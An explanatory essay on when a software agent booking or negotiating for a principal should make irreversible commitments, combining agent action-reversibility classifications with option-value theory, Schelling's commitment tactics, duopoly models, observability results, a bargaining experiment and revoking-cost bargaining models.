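# When an agent acting for someone else should bind itself: the value of irreversible commitment and its price in lost flexibility

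## Background: commitment, reversibility and acting for a principal

In law and economics, an agent is a person or system that acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. Estate agents, lawyers and purchasing officers are human examples. Companies now also give such work to programs built on language models, which can search the web, send messages, make reservations and payments, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. When the task involves a deal, there is also a third party, the counterpart, which may be a person or another program.

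A company might want to hold a staff event in June and ask a software agent to book a hall. The company is the principal and the owner of the hall is the counterpart. The agent might ask for a tentative hold, a reservation the company can drop at no cost. It might sign a contract with an exit fee, a sum agreed in advance that the company can pay to be released. Or it might pay in full with no right to a refund. If the contract binds the company only after a manager approves it, that approval is called ratification. If the talks produce no deal, they end in an impasse and each side is left with its fallback, which is another hall for the company and another customer or an empty evening for the owner.

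A commitment is a step that removes a party's later options or makes them costly. Full payment is a strong commitment, while a tentative hold is hardly one. A party's revoking cost is what it would lose by backing down from an announced position or promise. Such losses include the exit fee and the owner's goodwill for next year's event. Credibility is the counterpart's justified belief that the party will carry out the commitment. An agent that writes "this is our final offer" has committed the company only in words, so a sensible owner will wonder what the company would lose by coming back with a higher figure.

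Option value is the value of being able to change course after learning more. Commitment value is the principal's gain from the way a commitment changes the counterpart's behavior, such as the lower price an owner quotes to a customer who cannot cancel. A reversibility-preferring agent chooses the action it can undo, other things equal, which protects option value but may give up commitment value.

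### Why developers steer agents towards reversible actions

An agent can misread an instruction, rely on stale information or follow a malicious command hidden in a web page. Its user can also change their mind halfway through. These problems do less harm when the agent can undo its last steps, so developers want to know before it acts how reversible the action is. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort the actions of software agents into five classes and attach a default rule to each.

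| Class | What recovery requires | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent has changed | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the actor can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget |
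| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing suffices: the action disclosed something, destroyed something for good, or had another effect beyond recall or compensation | Never act alone |

An action qualifies as R1 only if the actor already has the authority to restore the earlier state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has acted on the change in the meantime. A hall booking meets neither condition, since the owner has to release the company and may have turned away another customer. It would fit R2 if it had a known cancellation fee.

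Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that software agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other programs. They placed 333 in R0, 115 in R4 and only 18 in R2. These ratings are drafts, and the counts are a rough guide at best. When one of the two checked a sample with the help of an AI system, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 came out as harder to undo. A firmer finding is that the protocol's own labels, which record such things as whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it, have no category for "reversible at a price". When Waghmare and Sufi translated those labels into their classes, 11 of the 13 compensable tools they could compare landed in R4 and the other two in R1. An agent that relied on the protocol's labels would treat most bookings with a cancellation fee as impossible to undo.

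In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) use four classes of action, with event planning as one of their test tasks. Searching for venues changes nothing, and the agent can rewrite a draft budget at will. It can compensate for booking the hall, ordering the food or sending the invitations, but only at a cost. The deposit and the final payment are irreversible. They conclude from this that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility". If a new instruction conflicts with a step that cannot be compensated for, the agent cannot fully satisfy the instruction, however well it plans. They advise designing actions so that agents can reverse them, and leaving irreversible steps until late.

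They also measured how much a late change of mind hurts an agent's results. In their simulated tasks, the user changed the brief just after the agent had taken its first step that it could not simply undo. In one run, the user switched from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after the dinner proposal had gone out. Agents running on DeepSeek-V3, a language model from 2024, scored 3.07 out of 5 on average when they undid the earliest conflicting step and replanned from there, compared with 3.79 when they knew of the change from the start. Another copy of a DeepSeek model did the scoring, and some of the gap probably reflects clumsy replanning rather than the effect of undoing steps. Still, the result gives some idea of why a developer would want an agent to delay steps that are hard to undo.

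The two classifications treat messages differently, which matters for any agent that negotiates. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put the deliberate delivery of content to an outsider in R4, because deleting the message does not make the recipient forget it. An offer to the owner of a hall is such a message, so under Waghmare and Sufi's stricter scheme the agent needs explicit authority before making it. Zhai and colleagues' scheme lets the agent make the offer without that authority and correct it later, and an owner who knows this has little reason to take the offer as final.

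An action can also become less reversible over time. In a test by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy of a file put everything back exactly as it was if nobody had touched the file since. Once a colleague had edited the file, restoring the copy erased the colleague's work every time. Similarly, the company can undo its hall booking more fully the day after making it than after forty employees have bought train tickets.

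### The value of waiting

The economic case for keeping options open is much older than software agents. It goes back to two 1974 papers on irreversible decisions, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. The usual illustration is a forest that its owner could clear for farmland. An owner who clears it now can never get the forest back, but one who waits can still clear it later and may by then have learned that it is worth more standing.

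The same reasoning works for the hall. Suppose that signing for a large one will turn out to be worth +60 to the company if the overseas staff come and −40 if they do not, and that the two cases are equally likely. Signing today is then worth

½ × 60 + ½ × (−40) = 10.

That is more than zero, so anyone who compares only "sign" with "never sign" would recommend signing. But suppose the company will know next week who is coming, and the hall will still be free at the same price. It can then sign in the good case and do nothing in the bad one, which makes waiting worth

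½ × 60 + ½ × 0 = 30.

The option is worth the difference, 20, all of which comes from avoiding a loss of 40 that would occur half the time.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, also defines the quantity as the expected value of waiting minus that of the better choice open to someone who must decide now. Arrow and Fisher's name for it, "quasi-option value", distinguishes it from an older concept that depends on risk aversion. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and the prospect of learning. If the company could cancel for free, it could sign today, cancel in the bad case and get its 30 without waiting. If no news were on the way, waiting would be worth no more than the 10 from signing now.

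Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. Write B for the uncertain worth of the act, E for an average over the possible cases, and let doing nothing be worth zero. Then

option value = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0).

The first term is the average result of learning which case holds and then choosing the best action for it. The second is the result of choosing once, based on the average across cases. By Jensen's inequality, the first can never be smaller than the second, so option value is never negative, even if the decision-maker does not dislike risk. Fisher also shows that option value is formally the same as the option to postpone an investment, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck had made familiar to students of business investment in a 1994 book.

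None of this means that waiting always wins, because delay can have costs that the example leaves out. The OECD chapter gives climate policy as an example: a government that waits for better science avoids spending money it cannot recover, but it also allows warming that it cannot reverse. An agent that lets a tentative hold lapse has closed off an option too. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later theoretical study, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, 

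finds that the pull towards the flexible choice holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails for a decision-maker who is very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

There are few estimates of how much option value matters in practice, and they disagree. The OECD chapter cites work on forests in Costa Rica, where option value mattered far less than getting the ordinary valuations right. It also cites a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. Respondents wanted compensation for deciding at once instead of a year later, equal to more than three quarters of their average willingness to pay.

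The calculation also assumes that nobody else reacts to the choice. In Fisher's version, the later benefit depends only on what the owner has built and on a random quantity. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that in Arrow and Fisher's setting the information arrives with time, whatever the owner decides about development. The assumption suits forests and much of what software agents do, since keeping a backup of a file does not change how the file behaves. But the owner of a hall may well react to whether the company can cancel its booking. If the owner takes 25 off the price for a booking that the company cannot cancel, signing today is worth 35, while waiting is still worth 30.

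### Schelling's observation

The American economist Thomas Schelling described the advantage of binding oneself almost twenty years before Arrow, Fisher and Henry wrote about the value of keeping options open. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) wrote that in a negotiation "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He started with a deal that both sides want at any price within a range. Whatever price one side insists on, the other knows that the first would give way rather than lose the deal.

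In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Telling the seller that $16,000 is his limit will not do much good, because it is false. So he makes it true by placing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Before the bet, he would have paid $18,000, since that still left him $2,000 better off. Now paying even a dollar over $16,000 would leave him about $1,000 worse off than walking away, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

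The $5,000 is a revoking cost in the sense above, and any sum over $4,000 would have been enough. The buyer has given up the freedom to pay more, which the seller was counting on. Schelling compares the position to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which asks who was last able to prevent an accident. The committed party leaves the final decision to the other side, having arranged matters so that only one answer makes sense. The device works only if the seller can see the bet and has not already made a similar one. A buyer acting for a board that has fixed the limit and cannot meet again in time may need no bet.

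In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling traced the idea to graduate school, where he had read reviews of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the 1944 book that founded game theory, but not the book itself. He kept seeing the idea at work during five years in Europe and Washington, where he worked on the Marshall Plan and in aid and military negotiations. He wrote it up after moving to Yale, and the essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He supported it with reasoning and cases, such as union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks so that the leaders cannot settle for less. He warned that an observer can seldom tell whether such a tactic is deliberate.

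His argument and the option-value argument are compatible, because only his depends on another party's response. The buyer of the house already knows what it is worth to him, so he loses no option value by committing himself. The owner of the forest is not bargaining with anyone, so a promise never to clear it would not earn better terms. An agent booking a hall has to consider both option value and bargaining, since it does not yet know how many people will come, and the price it can get may depend on how firmly it is prepared to bind the company before it finds out.

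## How a binding commitment changes what the other side does

A commitment helps a principal when the agent gives up an option, the counterpart sees that it is gone, and the counterpart's best reply changes to one that suits the principal better. Economists usually illustrate this with two firms that choose how much to produce, a case that Heinrich von Stackelberg worked out in 1934.

### Two firms that choose their output

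Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 120 minus their combined output. If the first firm makes q₁ units and its rival makes q₂, the first firm's profit is

q₁ × (120 − q₁ − q₂).

Whatever output the rival chooses, the first firm's profit is highest at q₁ = 60 − q₂/2, and the same rule holds for the rival with the roles exchanged. When the firms choose at the same time, each firm's output is the best reply to the other's only if both produce 40. The price is then 40 and each firm earns 1,600. Economists call this the Cournot outcome.

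Now let the first firm's agent bind it before the rival decides, say by signing delivery contracts that the firm cannot cancel. The rival will reply with 60 − q₁/2, so the first firm's profit becomes

q₁ × (120 − q₁ − (60 − q₁/2)) = q₁ × (60 − q₁/2).

The first firm's profit is highest at an output of 60. The rival then makes 30, the price is 30, and the firms earn 1,800 and 900. The commitment value is 200, and all of it comes from the rival's response. If the rival had stayed at 40, the price would have been 20 and the first firm would have earned only 1,200, 400 less than without the commitment. The rival's cut from 40 to 30 raises the price by 10 on each of the first firm's 60 units, which adds 600. The rival earns 700 less than it would have without the commitment.

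Once the rival has settled on 30, the first firm's best reply is to cut its output from 60 to 45 and earn 45 × 45 = 2,025. If its contracts allowed this, it would do so, and a rival that knew this would not have settled on 30. The rival would have made 37.5 in reply to 45, the first firm's best reply to that is 41.25, and so on until both are back at 40. An agent that preferred reversibility and kept the contracts cancellable would therefore earn its principal 1,600. That is 200 less than the firm earns with binding contracts, even though cutting output would gain it 225 if the rival stayed at 30.

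These figures assume that both firms know what demand will be; if they did not, waiting would have a value of its own.

### What a commitment needs in order to work

A commitment influences the rival only if the rival can see it. If the delivery contracts are secret, the rival must guess the first firm's output. It has no reason to guess 60, because the first firm gains nothing by secretly signing for that much, so both firms produce 40. Schelling pointed out that a party that stakes its reputation on a position needs both its opening offer and the final terms to become public, because otherwise nobody would learn that it had backed down.

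The firm must also be unable to revise its choice, either alone or with someone else's help. Schelling saw that the seller in his house example could get around the buyer's $5,000 bet. The seller could offer the person who had taken the bet a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave that person with nothing. Schelling suggested betting with so many people that the seller could not afford to bring them all into the negotiation. Delivery contracts have the same weakness if the customers would release the firm for a small payment. Commitments that a party can revoke in part, or that rule out only some of its options, are harder to judge. *The Limits of Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) shows that some commitments that rule out only some options leave a firm worse off than no commitment.

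Timing matters as well. If the rival has already fixed its output at 40, a contract for 60 brings the first firm 1,200 instead of 1,600. The loss is the same if the firm signs in time but the rival learns of the contract too late.

Finally, an irreversible act has commitment value only if it affects what the counterpart chooses. A ten-year office lease may be just as irreversible as the delivery contracts, but it does not change how much the firm will want to sell, so the rival still makes 40. Similarly, some hall owners charge everyone the same published price whether or not the booking is refundable. An agent that pays such an owner in full in advance gives up the company's chance to cancel and gets nothing in return.

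### When the counterpart's view is slightly unreliable

The other side rarely sees a commitment perfectly. A message can go astray, or a contract that looks final may contain a clause that makes it cancellable. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even the slightest chance of error eliminates the committed party's advantage.

The reasoning is easiest to follow when each firm has only two options. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) sets out a game of this kind. The duopoly has the same structure if the first firm must choose an output of 60 or 40 and the rival 30 or 40. Each cell lists the first firm's profit first.

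| | Rival makes 30 | Rival makes 40 |
|---|---|---|
| First firm makes 60 | 1,800 and 900 | 1,200 and 800 |
| First firm makes 40 | 2,000 and 1,500 | 1,600 and 1,600 |

Suppose the rival receives a report of the first firm's output that is wrong one time in a hundred, and is certain that the first firm has chosen 60. If a report of 40 arrives, the rival will assume it is an error and still make 30. But if the rival makes 30 whatever the report, the first firm would rather make 40 and earn 2,000, so the rival was wrong to be certain. The only stable pair of definite choices is for both firms to make 40, with the rival ignoring the report. This is true for any error rate, even one in a million.

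Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's claim depends on considering only pure strategies, in which players make definite choices. If players may also choose at random, with fixed probabilities, there is always another equilibrium close to the outcome under perfect observation, provided that the error is small. In the duopoly with a 1% error, the first firm produces 60 with a probability of 99% and 40 otherwise. Because it sometimes produces 40, the rival has reason to heed the report. A report of 40 is as likely to be false as true, so the rival is then indifferent between its two replies. The rival produces 30 about 49% of the time after a report of 40 and always produces 30 after a report of 60. Those odds leave the first firm indifferent too, and it earns about 1,797 on average, nearly the full 1,800. Güth, Kirchsteiger and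 Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found a similar result for larger groups. Except in special cases, at least one outcome possible under perfect observation is still approximately available when the noise is small.

Both equilibria are mathematically valid, so the dispute is over which one players would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory of equilibrium selection in which rational players choose the one that favors the first mover. Oechssler and Schlag studied players who learn or imitate over time. Nearly all the learning processes they examined could end at the Cournot outcome, and typically ended only there. The one exception relied on assumptions about the players' information that Oechssler and Schlag considered somewhat unrealistic.

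Experienced human players behaved more as van Damme and Hurkens had argued. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had students play five rounds of a game much like the one in the table, for money and against a new opponent each round. With a 1% error, 13 of 20 first movers made the committing move in the first round and 19 did in the last. With a 10% error, the number rose from 7 of 20 to 14. When observation was perfect, 14 of 20 also made that move in the last round. In a separate ten-round session with a 10% error, 9 of 11 first movers made it in each of the last three rounds.

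The second movers mostly treated the report as accurate. When it indicated the committing move, they gave the reply that Bagwell's equilibrium requires in only 16 of 212 cases, and the first movers learned to expect this. However, the groups were small and the game was simple. Play in the first round with a 10% error was also much closer to Bagwell's prediction, which matters for an agent that will meet a counterpart only once.

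A related difficulty arises when a rival can observe the commitment accurately but must pay to do so. A rival that is sure of finding a commitment to 60 will not pay to check, and a firm that expects no check has no reason to make 60. *The Fragility of Commitment* proves that even a small cost of observation reduces the players' equilibrium payoffs to what they would be if the first move were invisible. This holds for competition in prices as well as in quantities. Commitment regains its value if players are boundedly rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often than worse ones but still make mistakes. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found an equilibrium that preserves the full value even among fully rational players, when the second mover can pay for a more or less precise signal. An agent can avoid much of this uncertainty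 by making its commitment easy to verify, for instance by sending the hall owner the non-refundable payment itself instead of a description of it.

### When binding first does not pay

In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. The first player wins a dollar from the second if the coins match and pays the second a dollar if they differ. If both choose at random, each breaks even on average. But if the first player visibly commits to heads, the second shows tails and wins the dollar. The commitment is seen, final and early, and it changes the second player's choice, but the change hurts the first player. Parking inspectors who publish their rounds have the same problem, because drivers can use the schedule to avoid them.

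Economic theorists commonly hold that the power to commit cannot hurt, because a party can always bind itself to whatever it would have done anyway. In matching pennies, this means binding itself to a fair coin toss, which neither helps nor harms it. An agent that can bind its principal only to a definite action does not have this safe choice.

Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, gives a general condition under which commitment has no value. It concerns the commitment that is best for the party making it, and the counterpart's replies that give this party its best result. The condition holds if, after any slight change to the commitment, at least one of those replies is still a best reply for the counterpart. Roughly speaking, the counterpart would still be willing to give one of those replies after a small change, so the party would already have included any profitable change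 in its commitment. It therefore has no wish to revise its choice and does not need to bind itself.

When the counterpart has a finite number of options, there is an easier test. Write V(α) for the most that the committing party can get from a commitment α once the counterpart has given a best reply. If V does not jump at its highest point, commitment has no value. In matching pennies, a player who commits to showing heads with probability p gets

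V(p) = −|2p − 1|.

This rises steadily to zero at p = ½ and falls steadily afterwards, with no jump, so the player gains nothing by committing.

The duopoly in which each firm has two options gives the opposite result. Suppose the first firm can commit to making 60 with probability p and 40 otherwise. The rival is willing to make 30 as long as p is at least ½. At exactly ½, the first firm earns 1,900 on average if the rival resolves its indifference in the firm's favor. Just below ½, the rival switches to 40 and the first firm's average drops to about 1,400. The first firm's best commitment is therefore p = ½, the lowest probability at which the rival will still make 30. The firm would like to make 40 more often, and only its commitment prevents it from doing so and causing the rival to switch.

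Hancart's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a jump does not prove that commitment helps. The easier test also fails when the counterpart has infinitely many options. In the original duopoly, where the rival can choose any output, V is q₁ × (60 − q₁/2). This function has no jumps, but commitment is still worth 200.

An agent may gain by binding itself first but gain more by letting the counterpart go first. Suppose the two firms choose prices instead of outputs, and their products are similar but not identical. Each firm sells 40 units minus its own price plus its rival's price. If they choose at the same time, both charge 40 and earn 1,600. A firm that binds itself first should charge 60, and its rival does best by charging 50. The first firm then sells 30 units and earns 1,800, as in the quantity example, but the rival sells 50 units and earns 2,500, so each firm would prefer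 the other to move first. If the products were identical and buyers went wherever the price was lower, the rival could undercut the first firm by a cent and leave it with no sales. A supplier's agent that announces a final price while competitors can still quote risks being undercut in the same way.

### An experiment with binding demands

All these calculations assume that the counterpart cares only about its own profit. People often care about other things too, and Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested what happens to the value of commitment when people bargain. Two players had to divide 12 euros. Player A proposed a division, and player B accepted or refused it. If they failed to agree, A received 2 euros and B received nothing, so together they gained 10 euros from a deal.

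The experiment had three treatments. In the ordinary ultimatum game, B set a minimum acceptable share, which A did not see before making a proposal. In the unilateral treatment, A saw B's minimum before proposing, and B could not lower it afterwards. In the simultaneous treatment, both players committed to minimum shares at the same time and saw each other's before A made a proposal. If the two minimums added up to more than 12, no deal was possible.

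If both players care only about money, A should take everything in the ordinary game, because B gains nothing by refusing. In the unilateral treatment, B should demand 10, which leaves A with the same 2 euros as an impasse. The simultaneous treatment has many equilibria, since any two minimums that add up to 12 are best replies to each other as long as A asks for at least 2. But A has no reason to commit, because A can wait to see B's demand, match it in the proposal, and avoid the risk of a clash. If A reasons this way, B should again demand 10.

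The players were 288 students in Jena, 96 in each treatment. They kept the same role for 16 rounds and faced a new opponent each time. Nobody in the role of B demanded all 10 euros. Chlaß and Miettinen estimate that the average binding demand was 6.4 euros, which may be slightly high because their method treats a demand for 6 as somewhere between 6 and 7. The most common demand was an equal split. When only B could commit, about four fifths of experienced players in that role demanded 5 or 6 euros. In the ordinary game, where A had almost the same strategic advantage, about four fifths of experienced proposers claimed more than half.

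In the simultaneous treatment, players in role A committed even though they had nothing to gain by it. By the last round, their demands were indistinguishable from those of players in role B, and nearly everyone in both roles asked for 5 or 6. These demands were compatible, so the clashes predicted in theory had almost disappeared.

The table compares the predicted payoffs with Chlaß and Miettinen's estimates for the end of the experiment, in euros. The estimates for the simultaneous treatment add up to slightly more than €12 because they are statistical.

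| | Ordinary game | Only B commits | Both commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player A, predicted | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Player A, estimated | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Player B, predicted | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Player B, estimated | 3.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |

Commitment was worth more than 2 euros to player B and cost player A almost nothing. The extra money came from deals that would otherwise have failed. In theory, pairs should agree in all three treatments, but in the ordinary game many proposals fell below B's hidden minimum, and this did not improve with practice. By the end, agreement was about 21 percentage points more likely in the unilateral treatment than in the ordinary game, and about 26 points more likely in the simultaneous one. Almost every pair in the two commitment treatments reached a deal in the late rounds. Some of B's gain may therefore come from A knowing what B would accept, and the experiment cannot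 separate this from the effect of B being unable to give way. Chlaß and Miettinen write in their conclusion that B earned more than A when only B could commit, but they found no significant difference when they tested this.

They considered several explanations for the modest demands. A simple dislike of unequal results does not fit well, since the same kind of student made much greedier proposals in the ordinary game. They favor reciprocity, or a related concern that both sides should have comparable freedom to choose. In their model of reciprocity, a player whose opponent has ruled out an equal split becomes spiteful and will pay to reduce the opponent's income. Let θ be the amount such a player would give up to take one euro from the other. If B demands c euros, and c is more than 6, A prefers an impasse whenever

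12 − c − θc < 2, that is, whenever c > 10/(1 + θ).

With θ = ⅔, A refuses any demand above 6, so an agent that bound its principal to a demand for 10 would get nothing. In the ordinary game, a player B with the same θ would accept an offer as low as 4, because A keeps 2 euros in an impasse and a refusal therefore hurts A less. This value of θ reproduces both the greedy proposals and the cautious commitments, though Chlaß and Miettinen chose it after seeing the results.

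## What the ability to back out costs in bargaining

The players in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment could not lower a demand once they had committed to it. Most negotiators can, but they lose something by doing so, usually more the further they retreat. *Commitment Tactics* (1999), a chapter in a textbook on bargaining theory, calls such commitments partial. Schelling's union leaders make a partial commitment when they lead their members to expect $2. They could probably settle for $1.95 without much trouble, but they might lose their posts if they settled for $1.60.

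The higher an agent's revoking cost, therefore, the more committed it is, and an agent that can improve any offer at no cost is not committed at all. To see how this affects the principal's result, suppose the company would pay up to €600 for the hall and the owner would accept €500 or more. They then have €100 to divide. A price of €550 gives each side €50, and if they don't agree, both get nothing.

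### A share that grows with the cost of retreat

In Muthoo's (1996) *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, two sides simultaneously announce the share each wants. A side that ends up with less than it announced incurs a revoking cost, which rises with the size of the shortfall. The marginal revoking cost, k, is the extra loss from each further euro conceded. If the company has a k of 3 and demands 60 euros but settles for 50, it is left with 50 − 3 × 10 = 20.

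Muthoo assumes that when the demands clash, the two sides reach the Nash bargaining solution, and he does not model the haggling that gets them there. This solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over an impasse, after subtracting revoking costs. Under certain assumptions about these costs, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which a party's share rises with its own marginal revoking cost.

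The reason is easiest to see when k is the same for every euro. Write k₁ for the company's marginal cost and k₂ for the owner's, and suppose both are retreating from their demands. Moving one euro from the owner to the company is worth 1 + k₁ to the company, which receives a euro more and also retreats by a euro less. It costs the owner 1 + k₂. The product of the gains is largest when they stand in the ratio of 1 + k₁ to 1 + k₂, so the party that suffers more from retreating gets more. In equilibrium the demands add up to exactly 100 and nobody has to retreat, which makes the company's share of the whole

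(1 + k₁)/(2 + k₁ + k₂).

If the cost of retreating is 3 for both sides, each gets 50. If the company can retreat for free while the owner's cost is still 3, the company gets only 20 and pays €580 for the hall.

### Stick or accept

Some of this may depend on the Nash solution, which is a rule imposed from outside. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, replaces that rule with a choice by the parties.

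His game has two stages. In the first, both sides announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each side gets what it asked for plus half of anything left over. If they add up to more, a second stage follows, in which each side decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to stick to its demand or accept what the other has left for it. A side that accepts while the other sticks pays its revoking cost on the whole excess. If both accept, each gives up half the excess and pays its revoking cost on that half. If both stick, the talks end in an impasse.

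Suppose both marginal costs are 3 and the company hopes for 60. The owner could take the remaining 40, or it could demand 54, so that the demands exceed the total by 14. In that case the second stage looks like this, with the company's result first in each cell.

| | Owner accepts | Owner sticks |
|---|---|---|
| Company accepts | 32 and 26 | 4 and 54 |
| Company sticks | 60 and −2 | 0 and 0 |

The owner does better by sticking to its demand whatever the company does. If the company also sticks, accepting would give the owner 40 but cost it 3 × 14 = 42, so an impasse is better. The company can work this out, so it accepts the 46 that the owner has left, pays 42 for backing down, and keeps 4. The owner gets 54 instead of 40, so the company could not have held on to 60.

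Dutta works backwards in this way to find all the equilibria in which neither party randomizes. The opening demands must add up to exactly 100. If they added up to less, either party could have asked for more. If they added up to more, at least one party would end up with less than 100 minus the other's demand. That party would have done better to demand exactly that remainder at the start, since it would then have had nothing to revoke.

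That still allows almost any division, and the second stage rules out the lopsided ones. Let the company's demand be z₁, so that 100 − z₁ is left for the owner. The owner gains by asking for d more if two conditions hold. The increase must be large enough that the owner would rather have an impasse than back down, which means that k₂ × d is more than 100 − z₁. It must also be small enough that backing down still leaves the company with something, which means that (1 + k₁) × d is less than z₁. Together,

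(100 − z₁)/k₂ < d < z₁/(1 + k₁).

When the company demands 60 and both costs are 3, any increase between 13.3 and 15 will do, and the owner's 14 was one of these. When the company demands 57, the increase would have to be more than 14.3 and less than 14.25, so the owner has no such move. In general, the owner has one whenever the company's share of the total is above (1 + k₁)/(1 + k₁ + k₂). The same argument with the roles exchanged gives the least that the company can be pushed down to. Its equilibrium share therefore lies between

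k₁/(1 + k₁ + k₂) and (1 + k₁)/(1 + k₁ + k₂).

With both costs at 3, these limits are 3/7 and 4/7. The company gets between 43 and 57, and the price is between €543 and €557. The model does not determine where in this range the parties will settle.

The calculation also shows that a greedy opening demand can backfire by making the other side more willing to stand firm. The more the company asks for, the less the owner would receive by backing down, and the smaller the increase the owner needs to justify binding itself.

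### When one side can retreat for free

If the company's marginal cost falls to zero while the owner's stays at 3, the limits become 0 and ¼, so the company gets between €0 and €25 and pays at least €575.

Suppose the company tries for an equal split, and the owner answers by demanding 90. Backing down to 50 would cost the owner 3 × 40 = 120, so the owner will certainly hold to 90. The company can insist on its 50 and get nothing, or accept 10 and pay no penalty, so it accepts. It cannot use the same tactic against the owner, because it would have to prefer an impasse to backing down, and a party that can back down without penalty prefers any positive amount to an impasse. Both sides know the company will back down if the owner does not move, whatever it says about its final price.

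The company may still keep as much as 25, but only because the owner's cost is limited. At a split of 25 to 75, the owner is bound only if it asks for more than 25 extra, which would leave the company no reason to accept. An owner with a marginal cost of 9 could limit the company to 10.

The table gives the company's share for several values of its marginal cost, with the owner's fixed at 3.

| Company's marginal revoking cost | Range in Dutta's model | Share in Muthoo's model |
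|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 25 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 to 40 | 33 |
| 3 | 43 to 57 | 50 |
| 10 | 71 to 79 | 73 |

Although the two models treat a clash of demands quite differently, Muthoo's figure falls inside Dutta's range in every row. On Muthoo's figures, being able to back out freely costs the company 30 of the 100 euros when the owner's revoking cost is 3 and the company could have matched it. Dutta also proves, without assuming a constant cost per euro, that raising a party's revoking costs raises both the best and the worst result it can get in equilibrium.

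The company does worse because its revoking cost is lower than the owner's. If neither side has a revoking cost, Muthoo's formula gives an equal split, while Dutta's range runs from 0 to 100, which rules out no split. If both costs are very high, the range shrinks almost to a point that depends only on the ratio of the costs. A company with a cost of 100 facing an owner with a cost of 300 would get about 25, half of what it gets when both costs are 3. Two agents that can both revise every offer have no such disadvantage against each other, so a developer judging whether a reversible agent will bargain badly has to know how firmly its counterparts can bind themselves.

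In both models, nobody incurs a revoking cost in equilibrium. The prospect of incurring one is enough to change the demands. Commitment therefore seems to offer an advantage at little loss, but this result depends on both sides knowing all the figures.

### A small chance of being stubborn

Parties often do not know how firmly the other side is bound, and this can help even someone who could back down without penalty. Economists usually study the effect with a model that Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul published in 2000. In the model, each side thinks there is a small chance that the other is a stubborn type who will never accept less than its announced demand. A flexible party can then pretend to be stubborn, and it becomes more convincing the longer it holds out.

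Suppose the company and the owner both demand 60 and each day of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1%. A party that gives in gets 40, so it loses 0.4 by waiting another day. If the other side gives in first, it gains 20. Waiting is worthwhile only if the other side has at least about a 2% chance of giving in that day. As flexible parties give in at this rate, the probability that a party still holding out is stubborn grows by about 2% a day. If that probability starts at 4%, it reaches 100% after 161 days. If it starts at 1%, it takes 230 days.

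No flexible party would keep holding out against an opponent who is certainly stubborn, so the two sides must become certain of each other's stubbornness on the same day. If the owner is initially thought 4% likely to be stubborn and the company 1%, this can happen only if the company gives in at the start with a probability of 75%. A company that has not given in is then thought 4% likely to be stubborn, the same as the owner. Although the two sides differ only in these starting probabilities, the owner expects 55 on average and a flexible company expects 40.

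The suspicion also discourages greed. Suppose the owner demands 90 instead, while the company still demands 60. The company now gets only 10 by giving in, so it loses little by waiting, while the owner forgoes a secure 40 for as long as it holds out. The suspicion that the company is stubborn therefore grows four times as fast as the suspicion about the owner. To keep the two in step, the owner must give in at the beginning with a probability of about 87%, so a flexible company expects about 54. But if the owner is sure that the company is flexible, the company gains nothing by holding out and accepts 10 at once.

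This matters for software agents because their developers often publish the rules they follow. Suppose the developer of the company's agent states publicly that it prefers steps it can undo and treats every offer as open to revision. That statement reduces the owner's suspicion that the agent will hold to its offer from 1% to zero. It also applies to every copy of the agent, so an owner who has seen one copy raise its "final" offer has reason to expect the same from the others. A human buyer who is just as flexible but keeps it private leaves the owner with some of that suspicion.

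The policy lets the agent refuse a price and walk away, but the owner may expect it back the next morning because breaking off talks is among the easier things to undo. A preference for reversibility might also make the agent slow to sign, since a contract is harder to undo than another day of talks, and the owner could mistake that slowness for toughness. An owner who understood the agent's rules could overcome its reluctance to sign by offering free cancellation along with a high price.

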